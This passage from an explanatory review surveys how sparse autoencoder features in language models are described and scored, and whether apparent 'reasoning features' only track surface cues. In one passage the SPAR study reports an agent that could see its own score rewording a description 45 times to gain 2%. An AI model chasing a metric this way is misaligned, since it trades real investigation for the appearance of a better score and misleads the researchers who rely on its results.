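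A larger concern is that the edits for a property may consistently change something else too. One example removes a simile by shortening "Her eyes shine like stars" to "Her eyes shine", which also removes the word "like". If most of the simile pairs do this, a feature that detects "like" will score as well as one that detects similes. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the ten best features for each property and flag spurious ones. A more direct test would be to run the feature on a sentence such as "I like tea", which contains "like" but no simile.

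Their second index, feature intervention confidence (FIC), measures whether a feature affects what the model writes. The researchers set the feature's activation to 10 to strengthen the property and to 0 to weaken it, and GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent. They did the same with randomly chosen features as a control. If P is the success rate with the chosen feature and P₀ the rate with the control, the two effects are:

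$$E_{strengthen} = \frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}, \qquad E_{weaken} = \frac{P - P_0}{P}$$

FIC is the harmonic mean of these effects, with an adjustment when one is negative. The table gives it as a percentage.

| Property | Strengthening: feature vs control | Weakening: feature vs control | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% vs 4% | 48% vs 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 52% vs 24% | 48% vs 40% | 22.9 |
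| Causality | 32% vs 20% | 40% vs 36% | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72% vs 52% | 48% vs 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60% vs 32% | 44% vs 20% | 46.9 |

Strengthening the features worked better than the control for all five properties. Weakening them clearly worked only for politeness, and for similes it did slightly worse than the control. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is switched off. The pairs therefore gave good evidence about when these features fire, but much less about whether the model needs them to produce the properties.

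### Testing descriptions on the live feature

LinguaLens starts with a property and looks for a feature that detects it, but researchers more often have a feature and want a description of it. Several recent systems have a language model propose descriptions and write texts to test them, then measure the feature's activation on those texts.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several roles, all played by GPT-5. One writes four candidate descriptions from the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly. Another writes a test text for each candidate, and the program runs it through the target model. Depending on the activation, the system accepts the candidate, rejects it, revises it or tries a different test. A feature can have several accepted descriptions if it responds to several unrelated things.

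The tests often showed that a feature was narrower than its published description. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, described one as detecting English contractions with "n't". The feature didn't fire on "won't" or "don't", and SAGE concluded that it detects the ending of "can't". Another feature, which responds to programming code that locks shared data, didn't fire on "He turned the lock on the door", which rules out the explanation that it detects the word "lock" alone.

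Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions for both. They measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably a language model can use a description to write new texts that activate the feature, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the description predicts activations on existing texts. Averaged over all models and layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The difference in predictive accuracy was smaller, with SAGE at 0.71 and Neuronpedia's method at 0.64.

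A description that is too narrow can still get a high generative score, because every text written from it may activate the feature even if many other kinds of text would too. Predictive accuracy can reveal such omissions, and it improved much less than generative accuracy. Still, a generative accuracy of 0.30 means that most of the standard descriptions were poor guides to activating the feature. In a similar example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written to match the description "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate a feature that turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

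The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* start from a concept and look for a feature that matches it. Claude Opus 5, looking for a feature that represents cats, found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which activated it at 44.0 and 24.5. The candidate evidently detected the letters "cat", so Claude rejected it and chose a better one.

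In another task, Kimi K3 looked for a feature that represents Portuguese. The feature it chose scored 26.3 on a Portuguese sentence about buying fruit at the market, 1.8 on the Spanish translation and 0 on the English one. It also scored 0 on an English sentence about Portugal. These comparisons are strong evidence that the feature responds to the Portuguese language rather than to the sentence's content or to Portugal as a subject.

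A good test doesn't help if the agent misreads the result. In the same task, Claude Opus 5 compared matching Portuguese, Spanish and English sentences and submitted a feature that scored higher on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and found that its candidate scored 70.3 on a medical history without any symptoms. It dismissed this score as negligible and submitted the feature.

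In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that tests each description of a feature on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures and then revises them, up to four times. The initial description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After the tests, all the top descriptions included informal French, which was not in the original.

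The overall results are less convincing. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had one original description and up to four revisions, and with four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The rates therefore don't show that a typical revision was better than the original.

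### How detection and fuzzing scores work

To compare such methods, researchers need a way to score descriptions. The two most common scores are detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues introduced them as alternatives that require less compute than having a language model simulate the activation on every token.

In detection, a language model uses a feature's description to guess which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI supplies 50 passages that activate the feature, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random passages that don't.

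Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right words. Every passage activates the feature and has some words marked. The feature fires on the marked words in 50 of the 70 passages and on other words in the remaining 20. The language model has to decide which passages have the correct words marked.

EleutherAI summarises the answers as balanced accuracy, which is the average of two success rates, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. Guessing gives 50%. In detection, a description that is too broad can do very well, because random passages rarely expose it. The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of its firings follow each word, that none of the random passages contains "stop", and that the language model applies every description perfectly:

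| Description | Score with random negatives | Score with near misses such as "please stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on "stop" (too broad) | 100% | 50% |
| Fires on "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 75% | 75% |
| Fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 100% | 100% |

With random negatives, the correct description can at best tie with the overly broad one, and it loses if its extra conditions cause the language model to make even a few mistakes. When the negatives are near misses, the correct description scores higher. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It also found that its language model usually failed to detect when fuzzing had marked the wrong words.

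### The SPAR study

Parkhamchuk and Payne directly tested whether careful experiments produce better descriptions, in a project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme. They first checked the standard method, EleutherAI's Delphi software, which writes a description from activating examples without experiments. They required a description to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, survive attempts to disprove it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

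Of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 19 had a description that failed at least one of these requirements:

- Seven descriptions were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature seemed to be mainly about predicting the next word.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One used 89 words for what the researchers expressed in 14.

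They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, change a feature's activation while the model was writing, and score its own descriptions. With its most useful tool, it could test a description by writing texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, contrastive pairs in which only the supposed cause changes, and edge cases meant to prove the description wrong. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video". The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for a description without experiments.

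For comparison, human experts in interpretability wrote descriptions after testing prompts and changing activations. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that all three methods described. The embedding score measures how similar a description is to the texts that activate the feature.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
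| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent did no better than a method that runs no experiments, and the people who investigated the features by hand did much worse.

### Does careful testing add little, or do the scores miss it?

The simplest interpretation is that contrastive pairs and break tests add little. A good language model may already infer most of what matters from activating examples, so the extra tests rarely change the description. The agent's and Delphi's scores also had a correlation of 0.81 across features.

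However, the agent wasn't a very good example of careful testing. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model more than a year old, and it forgot earlier findings during long investigations. It could also see its own score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its description 45 times to gain 2%. As the researchers improved its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

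Parkhamchuk and Payne favour a different reading, that the scores penalise precise descriptions. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their description scored only 59%, although it covers everything in Delphi's. The extra phrases are rare, so they can't have caused many false alarms in random text. Most likely, the language model doing the scoring had trouble applying the more complicated rule.

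Two other results support this reading. The experts' description of another feature was accurate when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. On the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the description as a rule, the experts' descriptions were less than two points behind.

Detection is the wrong test for some features. The experts wrote that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This describes the model's output, so it gives a scorer little help in recognising activating texts. The experts' description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind.

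How far the scores can be trusted depends on how stable they are. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by changing one part of the scoring procedure at a time and checking whether the same features still scored high or low. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The researchers call a share of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor. In each cell, the first number is for the language model Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

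| What they changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random choice of activating examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A different random choice of examples largely changed which features scored best on detection. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed. Some dependence on the texts may be legitimate, since a feature can be easier to describe on Wikipedia than on programming code. But scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text. Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

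These results make the first reading hard to support. The agent and Delphi differed by 2.2 points over 27 features, and another choice of examples could probably reverse the difference. The comparison is therefore too weak to show whether testing helped.

The experts' deficit of more than 20 points on detection is probably too large to be noise. Detection scores also changed little with rewording, so the experts' choice of words probably isn't the whole cause. More likely, the scoring model did poorly with the conditions, exceptions and claims about outputs that the experts included. The stability study can't confirm this because it measured whether scores are consistent, not whether they reflect a description's quality.

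A more direct comparison would score the same descriptions on near misses. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a test that pairs a text that activates the feature but not a similar feature with a text that does the reverse. A language model then chooses which text fits the description better. If the description is equally true of both features, the model chooses correctly about 50% of the time.

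McCann is motivated by the fact that many features share a description. In a public collection of 722 features described by experts, 82% shared a description with at least one other, and 101 had the description "plural nouns". Those 101 come from two models and many layers, so some of the overlap is harmless. McCann has not yet run the proposed test with a language model.

Some features may have no good short description. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the best score of any method averaged 91.6% for features that activate mostly on one token and 76.7% for those whose activation is spread over many tokens, although each group had only five features. They regard this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) questions whether a feature needs a concise description to be interpretable. It defines a feature as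 interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and tell activating texts from non-activating ones. Boundary pairs could help someone learn to do that even if nobody can put the difference into words.

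## The case that flips show surface cues and not meaning

People who apologise usually write "sorry", and people who work through a problem on paper often write "wait" or "therefore", so a feature that responds only to the word will fire on most texts that contain the concept. Sceptics think that many features described in terms of a concept respond only to such words.

Searching for the smallest edit makes it easier to mistake a feature that depends on both a word and the reasoning around it for one that detects only the word. Removing the reasoning from a paragraph may require rewriting all of it, while removing "wait" changes one word. If a feature needs both to fire, the search will return the one-word edit. It would return the same edit if the feature depended only on the word.

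The most detailed evidence for the sceptics concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues looked for such features in six language models and found none that met their criteria (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026).

### Choosing candidate reasoning features

Earlier researchers had found "reasoning features" by running a model on chains of thought, which are texts that work through a problem step by step, and on texts without such steps. They then picked the features that responded much more strongly to the chains of thought.

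Ma and colleagues chose their candidates in the same way. One collection of reasoning texts covered 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and another covered 6,000 questions on general subjects. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large public collection. The researchers cut the texts into passages of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, and calculated a measure called Cohen's d:

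$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here ā_R and ā_N are the feature's average activations on reasoning passages and ordinary ones, and s is the standard deviation within the two groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the activations follow bell curves, a random reasoning passage scores higher than a random ordinary one 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and 71% of the time when it is 0.8.

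For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, so they responded differently to the two kinds of text. But chains of thought also differ from ordinary text in vocabulary and style. In six comparisons on Google's Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Features for reasoning in general should overlap more, although mathematics and general questions may need different kinds of reasoning.

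In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show that a contrast between two groups of texts can easily pick up a difference other than the intended one. They trained an SAE on solutions that had received high or low scores during a model's training, and found features that separated the two groups. But 99% of the high-scoring solutions had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-scoring ones. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on new texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was finished reached 0.70, although this figure varied a lot between test runs. The contrast between good and bad reasoning was therefore largely a contrast between complete and incomplete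 answers. The SAE features could have separated the groups without representing the quality of the reasoning, though this doesn't prove that they responded to completeness.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

If a feature detects reasoning, adding a few words to a text without reasoning shouldn't activate it much. To test this, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens that activated each candidate feature most on average. They inserted some of these tokens into 500 ordinary passages and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unmodified ones.

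They tried eight ways of doing this. In some, they put three tokens (about 5% of a 64-token passage) at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or used them to replace random words. In others, they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with words that often precede them. They then classified each feature by the largest effect from any of the eight methods. The table shows the results for the 14 combinations in the main experiments.

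| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | 10–55% |

The paper's main result, which combines the three token-driven classes, is that between 45% and 90% of the candidates activated after a few tokens were inserted. For features with a small effect, "activated" means only that the average activation rose slightly, and the feature may not have crossed any threshold on most passages. The large effects are better evidence, and on average 44% of the candidates showed one.

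The results also depended on the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates showed a large effect. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features therefore probably account for much of the rise in the average.

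Inserting a word may also change more than the surface text. After the word "wait", a language model may predict a change of mind. A feature that represents this prediction would fire even though the passage contains no reasoning, and the insertion test would count it as token-driven.

### Writing counterexamples with a language model

Some candidates barely responded to inserted tokens, so they might have detected something more abstract. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in total, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to prove that they didn't represent reasoning:

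1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that activate it, and proposes a description of what it detects.
2. Gemini writes five texts that fit the description but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if its activation is more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages.
3. Gemini writes five paraphrases of those passages, which should keep the reasoning but change the wording and style. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is less than 5% of that highest activation.
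4. The process repeats until there are at least three false positives and three false negatives, or for ten rounds at most.

Based on this evidence, Gemini then classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features that the researchers tested in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

The counterexamples show what some of these features respond to. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on the word "I" in plans for answering questions about AI, but also on "First, I need to catch my breath", from a story about someone running late for work. Another fired on a passage that worked out how to share four bananas between two friends, and on bookshelf assembly instructions with phrases such as "I first need to determine". It hardly responded to "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." Gemini's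 explanation was that this feature detects first-person planning language.

The false positives are convincing evidence that these features aren't specific to the kind of reasoning found in chains of thought. The paraphrases are less reliable evidence. One original passage, about the ethics of AI, included "I need to consider the various aspects of AI development". Gemini's paraphrase began "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". This replaced planning with a conclusion, so a feature that represented planning should respond to the original and not to the paraphrase.

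In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened three candidate features while Gemma 3 12B solved problems. Accuracy didn't improve in any of the six comparisons, and on a set of difficult science questions it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. These results are weak evidence about what the features represent, because such a strong intervention could disrupt the model whatever the features mean. The researchers don't consider the experiment a reliable test either.

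### What the counterexamples count against

All the counterexamples came from editing or writing texts and running them through the model, as boundary searches do, so they are a poor argument against using edits to study features. But they do count against choosing features by contrast alone, and against treating the first edit that flips a feature as proof of what it means. In the examples above, further edits replaced the vague label "reasoning" with a much more specific one, such as "I" in "First, I need to". Ma and colleagues recommend using contrasts to generate hypotheses and then testing them in this way.

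A boundary search could make these results more precise. The paraphrases differ from the original passages in many words, so they don't show which change switched the feature off. A program could start from a paraphrase and undo the changes one at a time, as in the parcel example.

There is also room to dispute what should count as a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues require three things:

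- The feature fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the style but keeps the logic.

They describe this definition as intentionally strict, and few features of any kind may satisfy it. Gemini could write 50 texts of each type over ten rounds, and three failures of each type were enough to stop, so a feature could respond correctly to 47 out of 50 and still fail. Most features did much worse. Of 153 features, 75% reached the stopping point within two rounds, so at least three out of ten texts of each type succeeded as counterexamples. But Gemini designed these texts to mislead the feature, so the failure rate on ordinary text could be much lower.

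The researchers also couldn't check whether their procedure would recognise a feature that represents reasoning, because no such feature is known. They acknowledge that a feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that the model might spread its representation of reasoning over many features, and their results don't rule out either possibility.

A feature that doesn't meet the definition of a reasoning feature may still detect more than a surface cue. For example, "first-person planning language" covers "I need to", "I should" and "my approach begins with", so a feature that detects it responds to something more general than a word. Calling it a reasoning feature would be wrong, but an accurate description of it still involves the meaning of the text.

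### Why sparsity could favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They assume that the model's vector for a piece of reasoning is the sum of a cue and the content. The cue, such as the word "wait", always has the same direction and a strength of a. The content varies from text to text, and they treat it as random, with a typical overall size of b, spread evenly over n directions.

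The SAE has to reproduce this vector while paying a penalty of λ for each unit of activation. The best solution is to shrink every activation by λ/2 and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large number, so it survives with a small loss. The content consists of n numbers with a typical size of b/√n. When n is large, almost all of them fall below the cutoff and disappear. If K is the sum of the squares of the content activations that remain, the theorem says that its expected value is limited by:

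$$E[K] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

For example, if the cue and the content are the same size (a and b are both 1), λ is 0.5 and n is 100, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75. The content numbers are typically around 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. Since u is 2.5, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.014 for the expected sum, which would be 1 without the penalty, so at most 1.4% of the content remains.

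The researchers describe their model as motivation for the experiments, not as a full account of SAEs. The model assumes the SAE already has a perfect set of directions, all at right angles to each other, and leaves out how training finds them. Its penalty is also simpler than the one in many current SAEs, which depends on how many features are active. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

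The sceptics' case depends most on the assumption that the cue is the only thing the reasoning texts have in common. A model could also have a stable direction for "this text is working through a problem", and the same mathematics would preserve it just as well as the direction for "wait". The theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to keep whatever is stable, but only experiments can determine whether what is stable is a word or a concept.

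### Training autoencoders on longer passages

Part of the problem may be that a standard SAE has to reproduce the vector of every token, which rewards it for recording details of wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead trained SAEs on the average of the model's vectors over passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

They then drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. A feature passed their test if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept and no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. Only 17.2% of features passed in a standard SAE, compared with 34.8% in the best one trained on averages. But the features that failed aren't all word detectors, because a feature with no clear pattern also fails.

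A second experiment tested whether the SAEs could detect backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another. Wang and colleagues give the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word but doesn't describe a change of plan. When they removed such cue words from the texts, standard SAEs found less than 5% of the cases of backtracking, and an SAE trained on averages found 66%. These figures don't count false alarms, so they don't show how selective the better SAE is. But the gap suggests that the language model represents more about backtracking than the cue words, and that standard SAEs miss most of it.

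Even in standard SAEs, few features seem to detect only a single word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) puts the share at 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The test was conservative because a feature counted only if its 20 most activating tokens were mostly forms of one word. A feature that fires on "first", "next" and "then" wouldn't count, although it could also be responding to surface cues.

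### Features that miss similar texts

If a feature depends on a surface cue, it should sometimes fail to fire on texts that have the right meaning but lack the cue. Tian and colleagues measured such failures in the study mentioned in the background section. For each feature, GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten new texts based on 15 short excerpts that activated the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The researchers didn't give the model a description of the feature, because descriptions were sometimes too general and, in early trials, including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

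Human judges generally agreed that the missed texts resembled the real examples, and rated only one of the 62 they saw "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't just approving everything.

Sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE. All these figures leave out features that rarely fire or that need a longer context, which made up 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones. The results for the excluded features could be quite different.

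These averages are high, so most of the features in the study fired on most of the similar texts. That isn't strong evidence that they detect meaning. A feature that fires on the word "watermelon" would probably get a perfect score, because nearly every text similar to its examples would contain the word. Karne's comparison of English and Serbian was a harder test in this respect, because translation changes almost all the words.

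Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a feature depends on a surface cue either. Tian and colleagues mention another cause, feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics stays off because a more specific feature for algebra has fired. This might also help explain the decline with width, since a wider SAE has room for more specific features. Absorption could also mislead a boundary search, because an edit that turns a general remark about mathematics into one about algebra might switch off the mathematics feature even though the text is still about mathematics.

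### Removing a cue while keeping the meaning

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cue, keep the meaning and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method, described earlier, does this mainly for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The method first has GPT-4o propose suspicious patterns in the training data and write each one as a short program that can check any text for the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that often accompany a particular answer. For example, when two sentences share many words, the answer tends to be "follows", and when the second sentence contains a negation, the answer tends to be "contradicts".

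In one pair, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version changes the reason to "this construction style is unknown" and makes some other changes. The sentences still contradict each other, but they no longer contain the negative words that the program looks for.

The table shows how much, on average, such edits lowered the probability of the associated answer for four of the patterns that both BERT and RoBERTa relied on.

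| Pattern | Associated answer | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 15.0 points |
| More than half the words in common | Follows | 13.2 points |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neither | 11.1 points |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 7.9 points |

So the classifiers did use these cues, but a fall of 8 to 15 points is often too small to flip a confident prediction. The true effects may also be smaller, because many edits removed several patterns at once and some changed the meaning slightly. A human reviewer judged that the correct answer stayed the same in 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs, and in 49 of 50 edited online comments from a separate toxicity test. Most of the sentence-pair edits that failed this check softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", which could legitimately lower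 the probability of "contradicts".

A cue can be common in the training data without influencing the classifier. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but removing this pattern had no reliable effect on either model. The test used only 27 examples, so it could have missed a modest effect.

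Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They removed words such as "excellent" and "terrible" while keeping the opinion the same. None of the 13 patterns had a reliable effect, and the average change in probability was less than one point. In long reviews, BERT could have relied on the remaining opinion words. This is less likely in the shorter texts, which averaged 19 tokens, and the change there was even smaller.

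This result shows why a one-word flip doesn't necessarily indicate a surface cue. Changing "excellent" to "terrible" might well flip such a classifier's prediction. But if replacing "excellent" with another expression of praise leaves the prediction unchanged, the classifier is responding to something the two expressions share.

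## What a flipped prediction can and cannot establish

Suppose a researcher runs both texts of a pair through the target model, and the feature fires on only one. Supporters and sceptics agree that the edit caused the flip, because nothing else changed. They disagree about whether an edit that switches the feature off shows that the feature detects what the edit removed, an inference that can fail even when every measurement is correct.

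### Edits that change several properties at once

In the parcel example, replacing "sorry" with "glad" removed both a word and an apology. Many edits change more than that. For example, replacing "excellent" with "not very good" makes a review negative, adds a negation and lengthens the sentence by two words. The feature could be responding to any of these changes, and undoing part of the edit doesn't always show which one.

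A language model asked to change only one property of a text may change others too. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting language models that grade answers, relies on rewrites meant to change only one property. Its analysis allows for rewrites that pass every check but still alter the content or introduce other changes. Checking that a review has become negative is easier than noticing that the rewrite also corrected the grammar or changed the tone.

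*RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting each text twice. It aims to measure how much a property such as sentiment affects a reward model, which scores other models' answers. A language model makes a positive text negative, then makes the result positive again. If the rewrites changed only the sentiment, the final texts would get the same range of scores as the originals. Their scores differed, so the rewrites must have changed something else too. *RATE* therefore compares the negative rewrite with the final positive one, since both contain unintended changes from rewriting.

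A researcher could run the same test on a feature. If the feature fires on the original text, stops firing on the negative version, and stays off when the text becomes positive again, the change in sentiment can't fully explain why it stopped firing.

### Features that need two properties, or either of two

Suppose a feature responds to lateness, to trains or to some combination of the two. The table shows what would happen under four possible rules.

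| Text | Late and a train | Late or a train | Late only | Train only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The train was early | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| The parcel was late | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| The parcel was early | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

If a feature responds only to text about a train being late, removing either the train or the lateness switches it off. If the search changes "late" to "early", the feature will seem to detect lateness, and if it changes "train" to "parcel", the feature will seem to detect trains. Both edits are valid and change a single word, but each reveals only half of the rule.

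If either property alone is enough, neither one-word edit flips the prediction. Someone who tried only those edits might conclude that the feature has nothing to do with trains or lateness.

The direction of the search helps to distinguish these cases. If a feature needs both properties, one change to "The train was late" is enough to switch it off, but switching it on from "The parcel was early" takes two. If it needs only one of them, switching it off takes two changes and switching it on takes one. Adding cue words to ordinary text, as Ma and colleagues did, can therefore give a different answer from removing them. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, however, since ten candidate properties have 1,024 combinations.

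The rule that a feature's flips suggest can also depend on the cutoff, even when the feature stays the same. Suppose lateness and trains each add 3 to a feature's score. With a cutoff of 5, the feature fires only when the text has both, and with a cutoff of 2, either is enough.

### Flips caused by competition between features

In some sparse autoencoders, the cutoff varies from text to text. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest scores, and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among those k. A feature can therefore switch off because other features' scores have risen.

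Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measure how close a feature is to this fate with a margin:

$$m_i(z) = a_i(z) - a_{-i,(k)}(z)$$

Here z is the model's internal vector, aᵢ(z) is the score of feature i, and the last term is the kth highest score among all the other features. The feature is among the top k when the margin is above zero. In this invented example, k is 2:

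| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the feature under study | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Score of rival A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score of rival B | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Score of rival C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest rival score | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Margin | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Active? | Yes | No |

The feature's own score didn't change. The edit added something that rival B responds to, and this pushed the feature out of the top two. A researcher who recorded only the flip would look for what the edit had removed and would probably draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature detects.

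To see how often features near the cutoff drop out, Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4o paraphrase a set of texts. They sorted the top 128 features for each original text by margin into eight equal groups and counted how many left the top 128 after the paraphrase.

| Margin on the original text | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.16 to 0.34 | 89.6% |
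| 0.34 to 0.56 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% |

Judging by the number of cases, the count seems to include features with negative scores, which were never active, so these aren't exactly the rates at which active features switched off. The researchers also averaged the model's vectors over each text, while most studies of features use single tokens. The trend is still very clear, and the margin also predicted which features would drop out at six other layers of GPT-2.

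When k, the number of features allowed to be active, rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although the autoencoder reproduced the model's vectors more accurately. Changing the total number of features made little difference.

A search for the smallest flip may be especially prone to this error, because small edits most easily flip features with thin margins. Recording the feature's score and the kth highest rival score for both texts would reveal the error. JumpReLU autoencoders avoid this competition because each feature has its own fixed threshold, but a feature just above its threshold can still flip after a trivial change.

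### What a claim of minimality asserts

People often describe the edit they find as the smallest one that flips the prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that if x′ is the closest text to x that gets a different answer, then every text closer to x must get the same answer as x. The pair shows the answers for only two texts, and one closer text with a different answer would disprove the claim.

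If changing one word flips the prediction, that edit is as small as possible, because no other text is less than one word away. A two-word edit is as small as possible only if no one-word edit flips the prediction. Researchers can check this for a short sentence, but when an edit changes more words, they usually can't check every closer text, so they can often only call it the smallest they have found.

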